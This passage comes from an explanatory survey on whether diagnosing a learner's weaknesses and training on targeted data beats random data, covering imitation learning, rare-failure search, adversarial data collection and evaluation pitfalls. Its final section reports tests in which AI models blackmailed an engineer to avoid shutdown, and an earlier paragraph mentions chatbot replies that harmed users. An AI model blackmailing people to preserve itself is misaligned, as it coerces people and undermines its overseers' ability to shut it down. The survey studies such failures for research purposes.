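4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, the developer keeps the version that did best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states. Recording more of the human teacher's laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were too similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

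In a Super Mario game, the teacher always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A learner that only watched the teacher often got stuck right up against one. DAgger's learner also reached that position, but it received the right action for it and learned to get free. The gain was smaller in reading handwritten words (85.5% of letters correct, compared with 83.6%). In that task, the learner's output affects only one part of its next input, the guess at the previous letter.

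DAgger's theoretical guarantee depends on ε, the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. These states are more varied than the teacher's own, so a simple learner may not get that error down to 1%.

Unlike the teacher in the maze, DAgger tests only the states that the learner reaches by itself. If a dangerous state comes up once in 10,000 runs, 20 rounds of a few runs each will almost certainly miss it. DAgger also requires its teacher to label every visited state, including the many in which the learner already acts correctly.

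### Who should choose the demonstrations

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009), Chernova and Veloso looked for ways to use less of the teacher's time. Their learner drives a simulated car at 60 mph among slower cars, and at each step it stays in its lane or moves one lane left or right. Each demonstration pairs a single state with the teacher's action. Every version of the learner began with the same 300 demonstrations.

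In two versions, the learner pauses and asks for help when a state is unlike any in its demonstrations or its confidence in its choice is too low. The first version uses one confidence threshold, picked by hand. The second calculates a separate threshold for each boundary between actions, based on how confident the learner was when it made mistakes at that boundary on held-out demonstrations.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time in collision, final test |
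|---|---|---|
| Teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, one threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner, separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner's requests and teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

When the teacher chose demonstrations in advance, the teacher had to guess what the learner would get wrong. The learner did worse with 1,300 of these demonstrations than with 504 it requested itself. But a learner doesn't ask for help when it is confidently wrong, and active learning has the same gap. Most of the remaining collisions happened when the learner moved into a lane too close to another car. The teacher could correct these mistakes by supplying the right action for the earlier state in which the learner had decided to move.

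Training with corrections alone took 156 fewer demonstrations than the combined method. However, the learner has to make a mistake before anyone can correct it, and training with corrections alone led to 278 collisions, compared with 188 for the combined method. With a real car, I would gladly give the extra demonstrations to have fewer collisions.

The study had only one teacher, who was also one of its authors. Each test drive lasted 1,000 steps, so 1.9% means 19 steps in contact with another car, which may have been just a few collisions.

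### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Corrections can't fix a failure that hasn't happened yet. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied simulated humanoids that had learned to stand. The typical one fell once in 110,000 attempts. A tester who picked starting poses at random would need more than 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more attempts than the humanoid made in training.

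A program can't learn to predict falls from so few examples. But the humanoid fell often earlier in training, and Uesato and colleagues used the records of those falls to train a failure predictor, a network that takes a starting pose and the stage of training and estimates the chance of a fall. To test the finished humanoid, they drew many random poses, ran it only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. They did the same for a simulated racing car, where the starting condition is the shape of the track and a failure is hitting a wall.

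| Median for finding one failure | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Attempts, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in attempts | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Speed-up in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |

For the humanoid, training the predictor took 70 minutes and the search took another 6, compared with 77 hours for random testing. A simpler method is to retry the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This took about 10,000 attempts for the typical humanoid, but it found no failures for one of the five because that humanoid had learned to handle all of those starting poses.

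A search that favours risky conditions doesn't directly show how often the system fails in normal use. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each failure. If the search picks a condition ten times as often as it naturally occurs, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. They needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

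The method assumes that the weak and finished versions fail in related ways, because the predictor has no examples of a kind of failure that only the finished system has. Uesato and colleagues found failures but did not train the system on them. A developer would do that next, as others have trained Go programs on their defeats.

Some of the failures may be unavoidable, such as those from a starting pose in which any humanoid would fall, and demonstrations can't help with those. One remedy is to choose training environments by *regret*, the best achievable reward minus the learner's reward. Suppose the learner scores 0 in an environment where nobody could score more, and 60 in another where the best possible score is 100. The regrets are 0 and 40, so the second environment is the better place to train, even though the learner scores higher there. As in the maze, the developer may not know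 the best achievable reward. The developer can use a strong teacher's score instead, but if the teacher fails too, the estimated regret will be zero even where a better policy exists.

### Deciding which conditions to vary

Each demonstration for a real robot takes a person's time, and so does setting up a new scene. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict which demonstrations will help most. They divide a robot arm's surroundings into factors such as lighting, camera position, table height and object position. Each demonstration changes one factor from its normal setting.

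For example, to estimate the value of more lighting demonstrations, they remove all the existing ones, then add them back in stages, training a new policy each time. They fit a power law to the success rates, much as Slice Tuner does for groups of data, and extend it to the number of demonstrations they can still collect. They measure success across all conditions, so the curve also includes any improvement that lighting data bring under other conditions. The main version does this for pairs of factors, which requires training fewer policies, and devotes all the new demonstrations to the pair with the largest predicted gain.

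The table shows average success rates on five simulated tasks.

| Where the new demonstrations go | 20 added | 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of factors with the largest predicted gain | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equally to all factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |

Collecting data for the weakest factor, the obvious response to a diagnosis, beat equal collection by only about three points. Using predicted gains to choose the data added another four to eight points. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between tasks. When the robot had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, all the factors mattered about equally, and spreading 20 demonstrations over all the pairs in proportion to their predicted gains worked better than concentrating them (67.5% against 62.0%). On another task, equal collection scored 62.7% with 20 added demonstrations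 and 56.6% with 100, so either the extra data hurt performance or results vary a lot between training runs.

On a real robot arm, the method raised success rates by up to 26% over the other strategies. Each policy had only about 15 trials, so one success changes its rate by about 7 points.

The comparison also leaves out the work required for the diagnosis. With five factors, the diagnosis takes 12 policies at 15 trials each, or 180 robot trials to decide where 20 or 100 demonstrations should go. Another version needs no trials. It replaces the success rate with a measure of how similar the policy's internal representations of the target scenes are to those of its training scenes. On three of the simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations added, this version averaged 66.9%, compared with 68.6% for the full method and 64.1% for equal collection.

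*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) searches for the conditions in which a robot fails. The method first runs the robot under a limited set of conditions and trains a network to place those with similar outcomes close together on a map. A second program then learns to move around this map towards failures without running the robot, taking the outcome at any point from the nearest tested condition. This lets it rank untested conditions. On four simulated tasks, its rankings of 21 such conditions were correct about 61% to 80% of the time.

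Sagar and colleagues then fine-tuned a policy for lifting an object on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest. This raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8% with 1.3 GB of data, while training on all known failures raised it to 85.5% with 9.0 GB. (The paper's text describes the larger set as randomly selected failures, but the results table lists it as all of them.) They did not try 1.3 GB of data collected evenly across conditions, so the experiment supports choosing among known failures but can't show that targeting failures works better than uniform collection.

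The weakest condition can change after each repair. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a paper on robots that move around and handle objects, uses a diagnosis to choose each change to the system and tracks how the mix of remaining failures shifts.

### Demonstrations for an agent that uses tools

A language model that calls other programs also acts over many steps. *Generalist Meets Specialists* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about traffic scenes, such as whether a car ran a red light. The agent may have to find the car, the signal and the stop line with separate tools, and a mistake in any of these steps can make the answer wrong.

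The researchers first train the agent by reinforcement learning, then average its rewards on each training question and select the questions with a mean below 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a question the agent gets right three times out of four is selected, so the selection includes many questions the agent can usually answer. Kimi K3, a much larger model, attempts the selected questions with the same tools, without seeing the agent's attempts or the reference answers. The researchers keep its successful runs and train the agent on every decision in them.

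| Demonstrations | Traffic-VQA accuracy | RoadSceneVQA score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 0.692 |
| For questions chosen at random, balanced | 41.2% | 0.684 |
| For questions with a mean reward below 0.8 | 44.8% | 0.694 |

Targeted demonstrations did 3.6 points better than random ones on Traffic-VQA, but only 0.4 points better than no demonstrations at all. So most of the advantage comes from the harm that the random set did. Kang and colleagues ran each version once and don't report how many demonstrations each set contained, so even the larger difference could be due to chance or to unequal amounts of data. (They also give 44.8% as the accuracy of the untrained model with the same tools, but 41.3% in this comparison, so one of those descriptions must be wrong.)

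The gain is small, perhaps because the teacher starts each question from scratch. Its demonstrations show how to avoid a mistake, but they may not include the states the agent reaches after making one. With DAgger, the teacher would instead label each state in the agent's own attempts with the action it would have taken there.

### Choosing the demonstrator

A stronger teacher can make this mismatch worse. In *ZPD Teaching Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Seita, Chan and colleagues (2019) trained a program on each of nine Atari games and saved 23 versions of it along the way. A new student then learned from a mixture of its own play and recordings of one of these versions. They compared six rules for choosing the version. One always used the highest-scoring version, four used the version 0, 2, 5 or 10 places ahead of the student's current level, and the last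 picked any better version at random.

Always using the highest-scoring teacher didn't produce the best average reward in any of the nine games. Using a teacher 10 versions ahead did best in four games, using one 5 versions ahead did best in three, and choosing a teacher at random did best in two. Over just the last 100 rounds of play, always using the highest-scoring teacher did best in one game, Pong, where nearly all the rules for choosing a teacher did equally well.

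A weaker teacher may be more useful because it spends more of its time in positions that the student will face. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the best teachers cleared most of the bricks and then often got stuck, sending the ball around the same path without hitting the last few. Their recordings therefore contained many nearly empty screens, which a beginner hardly ever reaches.

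The evidence is thin, since each result averages only two training runs. If all six rules were equally good, any one of them would have about a 19% chance of being the best in none of the nine games. The best gap also varied, and in Breakout staying 10 versions ahead was one of the two worst rules. A developer who has only recordings may need to try several teachers. If a strong teacher can label the learner's own states, as DAgger requires, the developer can use the teacher's skill without relying on the states the teacher would visit.

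## Whether targeted data beats passively collected data

A learner usually gets better at something after training on targeted data. It is harder to show that the learner improved more than it would have with the same amount of data collected without first diagnosing its weaknesses.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both learners should start from the same model and train on the same number of examples for the same number of steps. Researchers should also test the starting model, because comparing only the two trained models can't show whether either improved. Nayak and colleagues found that even the best ways of selecting data sometimes left a model no better than before fine-tuning.

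Training results depend partly on chance, such as the order of the examples, so each learner needs several runs with different *seeds*, the numbers that set those random choices. Dobhal and Singh trained one model three times from the same starting data, and it scored 0.715, 0.682 and 0.706 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many reported benefits of targeting are smaller than that spread. The random control should also get a fresh draw of data for each run, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky draw.

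Even with a good random control, a gain has two possible explanations. Suppose a model's inputs fall into four equally common groups, and the developer can add 1,000 examples (the figures are invented).

| Group | Error rate | Random control | Targeted | Same-shape control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 250 | 600 | 100 |
| B | 30% | 250 | 200 | 600 |
| C | 20% | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 10% | 250 | 100 | 200 |

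The targeted set favours the weak groups, which Dobhal and Singh call direction, and takes more than half of its examples from a single group, which they call concentration. The same-shape control has the same quotas of 600, 200, 100 and 100, but they are assigned to groups without using the error rates. If the targeted learner beats the random control but only ties with the same-shape control, the concentration produced the gain and the developer could have skipped the diagnosis.

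When two learners score the same, the test may have been too crude to separate them. A *positive control* checks for this by including a learner that should score differently. If that learner also scores the same, the tie is little evidence that the first two are equally good.

The last requirement is to count the resources used for the diagnosis. If the diagnosis takes as many resources as collecting 300 examples, a study should compare a model trained on 1,000 targeted examples with one trained on 1,300 random examples. Few studies do this. Each repair takes fewer resources if the developer can reuse part of the diagnosis. EvalTree's capability trees, for example, can be reused for any number of models.

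### A study in which targeting made no difference

Dobhal and Singh met all of these requirements except the last, and theirs is the clearest null result. Their learner outlines camouflaged animals. They trained it on 4,447 synthetic pictures with known outlines and wanted it to work on real photographs, of which they had 4,040 without outlines. They added 1,000 generated pictures as follows.

1. They sorted the real photographs into 75 clusters by their embeddings.
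2. They measured the learner's uncertainty on each photograph. A second copy of the learner holds a running average of its parameters, and the uncertainty is the amount by which the two copies' outlines disagree.
3. They gave each cluster a share of the new pictures proportional to exp(*e*/*s*), where *e* is the cluster's average uncertainty and *s* is the standard deviation of those averages. A cluster one standard deviation above another therefore gets 2.7 times as many.
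4. They filled each quota with generated pictures whose animals looked most like the photographs in that cluster.

The largest quota was 194 pictures, whereas an even split would have given each cluster about 13.

Their main score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for getting the animal's shape right. Before training, they decided to count a gap as real only if it was more than twice the standard deviation between runs and had the same sign for every seed. The table shows the results for their main model and test set.

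| Comparison | Seeds | Gap | Noise bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted against random | 3 | 0.0050 | 0.0179 |
| The same, with more seeds | 8 | 0.0024 | 0.0069 |
| Targeted by true error against random | 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0061 |
| Targeted against random, with more training steps | 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0116 |
| Positive control: targeted against an older training method | 3 | 0.0197 | 0.0060 |

The uncertainty scores were a poor diagnosis, with a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the clusters' true errors on the test set. To test whether this explained the small gap, Dobhal and Singh allocated the same quotas by true error, which no real developer could know. The gap stayed close to zero, as the third row shows. The fourth row is from a test that addresses a flaw in the original training schedule, which fixed the number of steps, so that new pictures displaced old ones instead of adding to them.

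Another version reversed the diagnosis, giving the largest quotas to the clusters where the learner was most certain. With eight seeds, it scored 0.0021 higher than the targeted version. That difference is within the noise, but if the direction of the diagnosis mattered much, reversing it should have lowered the score.

Concentration did have a visible effect on one of the two models. The targeted learner drew more accurate boundaries than the random control, by 1.37 times the noise bar, and the learner with reversed targets did so by 1.34 times. With only a random control, Dobhal and Singh might have attributed the improvement to the diagnosis. This evidence is weaker than the table because they added the measurement after seeing the main results, and the second model showed no such difference.

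### Why targeting failed there

The clusters were a poor guide to where the learner failed. Their silhouette score never rose above 0.16 out of a possible 1. Only about a fifth of the variance in error was between clusters, and the rest was between photographs in the same cluster. Even the exact average error of each cluster would therefore correlate at only about 0.45 (the square root of a fifth) with the error on single photographs.

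The quotas also went to the wrong kind of photograph. The smaller of the two collections supplied 24.8% of the 4,040 photographs but received 51.5% of the new pictures. The two clusters with the largest quotas together received a third of the budget, but they contained only 7 of the 2,026 test photographs.

The generator paints a new background around an animal cut out of an existing picture. Dobhal and Singh traced 8,885 objects in its output and found no sign that it had redrawn any of them. The learner was therefore getting more copies of animals it already had, however well they chose the clusters. The generated pictures covered between 13% and 54% of the range of the real photographs, depending on the embedding.

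Dobhal and Singh don't claim to have shown that targeting can't work, and their results don't show it. Their 95% interval for the benefit runs from −0.0020 to +0.0067, which rules out an improvement as large as the 0.0142 they reproduced for the method they built on, but not a small one. The positive control doesn't show that the experiment could detect a small benefit, because the control's effect was eight times the measured gap. With the spread they observed, they would need about 40 runs of each learner for an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 0.0024.

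The targeted and random learners also shared most of their training data. The new pictures made up 18% of the training set, and only about half of them differed between any two versions. The true errors used in one version showed where the error was high, but not necessarily where new pictures would lower it.

### Data that people write to fool a model

A person can also look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected more than 160,000 training examples this way for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

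1. A writer receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that fits the label.
2. The model labels the statement. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If it is wrong, two other people check the writer's label, and a third decides if they disagree.
4. A new model trains on the statements, including those that didn't fool the old one, and the next round begins.

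One passage described melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A writer submitted the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model classified it as correct.

The model became harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18% of all statements in the first round to 9% in the third, and the average time to find one rose from 199 to 284 seconds.

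Nie and colleagues then replaced part of a model's ordinary training data with an equal amount of the new data. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on the first round's test set, from 26.1% to 42.9% on the second's, and from 27.1% to 42.0% on the third's. Accuracy on ordinary test sets changed by half a point at most. The test sets from the three rounds favor the new data because they contain only statements that had fooled an earlier model. The new passages were also longer than many of the ordinary ones, so the writers' efforts to fool the model weren't the only difference between the new and ordinary data.

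*Dynabench* (2021) introduced a public web platform for collecting data this way. It hosts several tasks, and in each one people write examples over many rounds to try to fool the current model. Two later studies used the platform to compare such data with ordinary data, with better controls.

### One round against twenty

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had workers write questions about the same Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned some workers to try to fool a model, with a bonus of 15 cents for each success, and others to write with no model present. The study, including its pilots, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

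For each passage where at least one question fooled the model, the researchers built three training sets of equal size. The first held the questions that had fooled it, the second held a random selection of the same writers' questions, whether or not they had fooled it, and the third held ordinary questions. They trained each learner ten times. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the reference answers when the writers had been trying to fool BERT. Only the first two of the five tests contain questions written to fool a model.

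| Training data | Test aimed at RoBERTa | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 15.3 |
| Random questions from the same writers | 21.3 | 38.1 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 24.9 |

Training on the questions that fooled BERT improved results on other questions of that kind but worsened them elsewhere. When BERT itself was the model being trained, ordinary questions led to significantly better scores on 9 of 12 outside test sets. Mixing in older data didn't solve the problem. RoBERTa scored 61.9 on SQuAD after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered this to 58.2, while adding ordinary ones raised it to 66.6.

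The middle row suggests that keeping only the successes causes much of the harm. Writers learn what the model is good at and avoid it. In samples of about 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the successful ones. A question can also count as a success because the writer marked the wrong answer and the model gave the right one. Checkers saw only about a fifth of the questions, so the successes probably included more wrongly marked answers than the other sets.

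In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when writers continue for many rounds. Three groups each wrote 550 new statements per round, for 20 rounds, about the same ten passages. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool the same model throughout, and one tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round. The test set was roughly 1,000 statements about the same passages, which researchers had written without a model to fool.

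For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. By the end, the data from the group with the updated model were ahead, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than ordinary data. This implies an error rate of 15.6% instead of about 21%, a difference of roughly 5.5 percentage points. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, it scored 85.8% with the adversarial data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. That is 16% fewer errors, so only about half of the percentage-point advantage carried over to a model that the writers hadn't been trying to fool.

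Adversarial examples each cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues consider them better value because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better at first. Neither study found that targeted data helped in general on outside material. After all 20 rounds of the Wallace study, the three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy as the starting model on two outside test sets.

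The studies also differed in how thoroughly they covered each passage. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 training statements per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions. In a single round, a writer can keep earning the bonus with one trick, but once the model has learned that trick, the writer needs another. The statements written against the updated model were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones, and their grammar grew more complex over the rounds. Writing to fool a model therefore seems to help when there is enough of it to cover the material and the model will be used on that same material.

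### Evidence from newer models

In recent work, a program usually writes or chooses the targeted data. *PeerReveal* (2026) describes a detector for peer reviews that a language model has written or rewritten. The detector scored 71.0 (an F1 averaged over three classes) before its last stage of training. Training on reviews from a generator that had been trained against the detector raised the score to 81.2, while the same amount of text from the untrained generator raised it only to 72.4. Each result averages three seeds, with spreads of 1.4 and 0.7 points, so the gap of nearly nine points is unlikely to be due to chance. There was no same-shape control, so we can't tell whether the generator had found the detector's particular weak spots or had just become better at imitating people.

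Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, had a model attempt each school mathematics problem five times, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the 10% it failed most often. They emphasize the advantage over training on the easiest 10%, which was more than 30 points for two models. A random 10% is the better comparison. Training on it raised accuracy by 29 to 39 points, and training on the hardest 10% raised it by 1.0 to 4.7 points more across four models, with equal numbers of problems and updates.

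Hard problems probably helped because the model's attempts at them more often had mixed results, and it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same result. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of the training steps on hard problems produced both right and wrong answers, compared with 19% on random ones. On a test of tracking swapped objects, training on hard problems led by 4 to 15 points, but the test had only 125 questions.

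Liang and colleagues generated new problems from a model's persistent failures, added them to its training, and tested whether the original weaknesses had shrunk. The model solved more of the problems it used to fail than a copy that kept training on the original set, even though it trained on each original problem only a quarter as often. The largest difference (20%) was in intermediate algebra, one of the model's weakest subjects.

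Choosing prompts and answers by uncertainty has done worse. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in *online direct preference optimization*, where a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and the model trains to prefer that one. The method chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers that it rated furthest apart. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, it gave no consistent gain over random pairs, and each round took 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, by preventing the severe loss of general abilities that random selection sometimes caused. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

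### Where targeting has paid

Targeting has worked best when the diagnosis identified what the learner should practise. STAT's labels for missing skills led to better training data than a search for similar questions, while Dobhal and Singh's clusters, which revealed little about individual errors, gave no benefit. The new data must also contain something the learner lacks, such as a correct solution from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the learner must be able to solve the new problems at least occasionally.

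For targeted data to beat passively collected data, the weakness should involve cases that are rare in the general data supply, since a random sample already covers common ones. The weakness should also matter where the model will be used. Several of the largest gains were measured on tests that closely match the diagnosed weakness, and Kaushik and colleagues' results show that such gains can come with losses elsewhere.

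The amount of data at which targeting helps most depends on where the data come from. When someone selects examples from a fixed pool, the advantage of targeted data over passively collected data tends to shrink as they select more. When people write examples to make a model fail, and the model is updated between rounds, they can keep finding new failures. In that setting, the advantage appeared only after several rounds.

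The table compares data chosen by looking at the learner or its target task with data chosen without looking at either. Gaps are in percentage points unless the table gives another unit, and a plus sign means the targeted data did better.

| Study | Diagnosis | Control | Gap | Noise or main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobhal and Singh | Uncertain clusters | Random, same-shape | +0.0024 on a 0–1 scale | Bar of 0.0069, eight seeds |
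| Gao and colleagues (AdaVision) | Failures a user found | Plain pictures of the same objects | +8.7 | Test used the diagnosed topics |
| Chen and colleagues (HiBug2) | Worst tagged groups | Random pictures | +2.2 and +2.8 | Many regions overlap |
| Liu and colleagues (AuditDM) | Trained auditor | Questions from an untrained model | +1.3 to +6.3 | Control may have had worse answers |
| Tae and Whang | Learning curves | Equal split | Loss of 0.341 against 0.355 | No test of simply buying for the worst groups |
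| Rolf and colleagues | Learning curves | Equal or population shares | Lower error for the worse-off group | Recommended shares very unstable |
| Settles | Uncertainty | Random labels | +8.0 | One pair of topics, 30 labels |
| Karamcheti and colleagues | Mostly uncertainty | Random | No reliable gain | Eight methods, five models |
| Ribeiro and Lundberg (AdaTest) | Search for failures | Examples from templates | +20.9 on a harder test | Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.8 |
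| Nie and colleagues | People fooling a model | Ordinary data | +15 to +28 on adversarial tests, about 0 on others | Passages differed too |
| Kaushik and colleagues | People fooling a model | Ordinary questions | +9.1 on an adversarial test, −6.4 on SQuAD | Spreads of 0.6 to 1.6, ten runs |
| Wallace and colleagues | People fooling an updated model | Ordinary statements | 26% fewer errors | p < 0.01, five seeds |
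| *PeerReveal* | Generator trained against the detector | Untrained generator | +8.7 | Spreads of 0.7 and 1.4, three seeds |
| Xia and colleagues (LESS) | Influence on target questions | Random | +2.6 to +3.7 | Targets a task, not a weakness |
| Ivison and colleagues | Similarity to target questions | Balanced random | +9.4 | One run of the selection method |
| Nayak and colleagues | Similarity or influence | Random | Often positive at 500 examples, often none at 10,000 | Three seeds, varies with the pool |
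| Zeng and colleagues (EvalTree) | Capability tree | One general description | 2.5 times the gain on MATH | Five seeds, no randomly chosen capabilities |
| Gupta and colleagues (CRAFT) | Rubric criteria | Random | +3.1 (EvalTree +0.7) | About 1 point, without retraining |
| He and colleagues (STAT) | Missing skills | Ordinary questions | +6.3 | Standard error of 0.8 per score |
| Luo and colleagues (KITE) | Skill profile | Same method without the profile | +2.0 | One model |
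| *IndustryLLM* | Weak questions | Random questions | Small | No estimate of uncertainty |
| Liang and colleagues | Persistent failures | More training on old problems | +8.3 and +4.3 | Control had no new problems |
| Pikus and colleagues | Failure rate | Random 10% | +1.0 to +4.7 | Results tables give no spread between runs |
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertainty | Random pairs | No consistent gain | One selection method |
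| Wang and colleagues | Moves at five positions in a maze | Random demonstrations | Better students | Random probes did as well as chosen ones |
| Zayanov and colleagues | Watching the student drive | Random demonstrations | 46 rounds instead of 96 | Average of 16 runs |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | States the learner reaches | More of the teacher's laps | Falls stopped, but continued in the control | Needs a teacher to label every state |
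| Chernova and Veloso | Learner's requests | Teacher's choice in advance | 1.9% of time in collision against 2.7% | One teacher, short test |
| Zha and colleagues | Predicted gain per pair of factors | Equal collection | +6.8 and +11.5 | Wide variation between tasks |
| Kang and colleagues | Low average reward | Random questions | +3.6 | One run each |

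## Checking that the repair worked

Retesting a model on the questions it originally failed shows little about whether training on targeted data worked. The model may have memorised answers to very similar questions, and some of the original failures were due to chance. Developers often start with this retest because the questions are at hand, but four other checks are more useful. The first two usually need the fewest resources, and if the repair fails them there is little point in running the rest.

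1. **New questions from the failure region.** If the weakness was trigonometric geometry, the developer needs problems of that kind that nobody used for diagnosis or training.
2. **Related questions in a different form.** The same geometry could appear in a surveyor's notes, or in a request to find the mistake in someone else's solution. A model that improves only on the original form may have learned the format of the test.
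3. **Everything the model could do before.** Training on one weakness can damage other abilities, and small losses can build up if the developer repeats the cycle.
4. **A new search for failures near the old ones.** The first search found what the old model got wrong, and the repaired model may fail on different questions.

### Why the worst region improves without training

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% on every kind of question, and the developer tests 50 kinds with 25 questions each. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/25), or about 9 points. The lowest of the 50 scores will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations below the true value, or about 49%. The developer then trains the model on the lowest-scoring kind and retests it with 25 new questions. Even if the training did nothing, the expected score is 70%, an apparent gain of 21 points.

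This is *regression to the mean*. A score picked for being extreme is usually extreme partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next test. The effect remains even when regions really differ. If true accuracies also vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 9 points, about half of any region's shortfall is luck. A region that scored 50% has an expected true accuracy of about 60%, so it should gain about 10 points on a retest without any training. Larger tests reduce the problem. With 400 questions for each of 50 equally strong regions, the worst would score about 65%.

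Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, saw something similar with chatbots. They took conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and had models write new replies at 589 points in those conversations. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When GPT-4o replied to the same messages again, it showed substantially less harmful behaviour than in the original transcripts, although nobody had repaired it. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had selected the conversations for being harmful. Some of the difference may also come from features of the original chatbot that the test lacked, such as memory of earlier conversations.

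The remedy is to choose the weak regions using one set of questions and measure accuracy before and after the repair on another, so that bad luck on the first set doesn't distort the measured gain. A random control also reveals the false gain, because the control's score on the region would rise from 49% to 70% too.

The second set has to be large enough to show the improvement. If true accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, and the developer tests the original and repaired models on separate sets of 100 questions, the measured gain has a standard error of 7 points. With 400 questions in each set, it is 3.5 points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the error further, because neither can get an easier set by chance.

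### Keeping test questions out of the training data

These measurements depend on keeping the diagnostic, training and final test questions apart. If developers use final test questions to choose the weak regions, the selection effect returns. If final test questions end up in the training data, the model can memorise the answers. A less obvious leak occurs when a language model writes training examples from the diagnostic questions and some of those diagnostic questions also appear in the final test. Developers can also leak information by choosing the version of the repaired model with the best final test score, since that score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

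Dobhal and Singh found that 50 of the 76 photographs in the CHAMELEON test set were copies of training images. The usual check, *exact hashing*, missed them all because it compares short codes computed from each file's bytes, and saving a photograph in another format changes the bytes.

Dobhal and Singh compared the photographs themselves and found 41 copies with the same dimensions as the training images. To find resized or cropped copies, they matched distinctive points in two photographs, lined the photographs up and measured the remaining difference. This confirmed nine more. They couldn't settle another 16 cases, so only 10 photographs appear to be clean. One of those is identical to an image in the set they used to choose between saved versions of a model.

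They expected the copies to inflate scores on CHAMELEON but found no sign of it, since the copied photographs were about as difficult for the models as the others. They still recommend dropping the test set, because ten photographs are too few to replace it. Exact hashing will also miss a reworded text question. A developer can use embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test question, then read the closest pairs.

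### Anthropic's training against blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published tests in which AI models acted as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour away.

The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. After training on these, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 15% of test runs, down from 22%. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions that led the model to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on those answers cut the rate to about 3%, and training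 on almost three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's automated assessment, which takes a different form and covers a wider range of situations. This makes the 1% misleading. The developer can no longer use the original test to detect the problem, though much of the problem may remain.

Another dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model only has to answer, not act. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour among the experimental models compared in the wider assessment.

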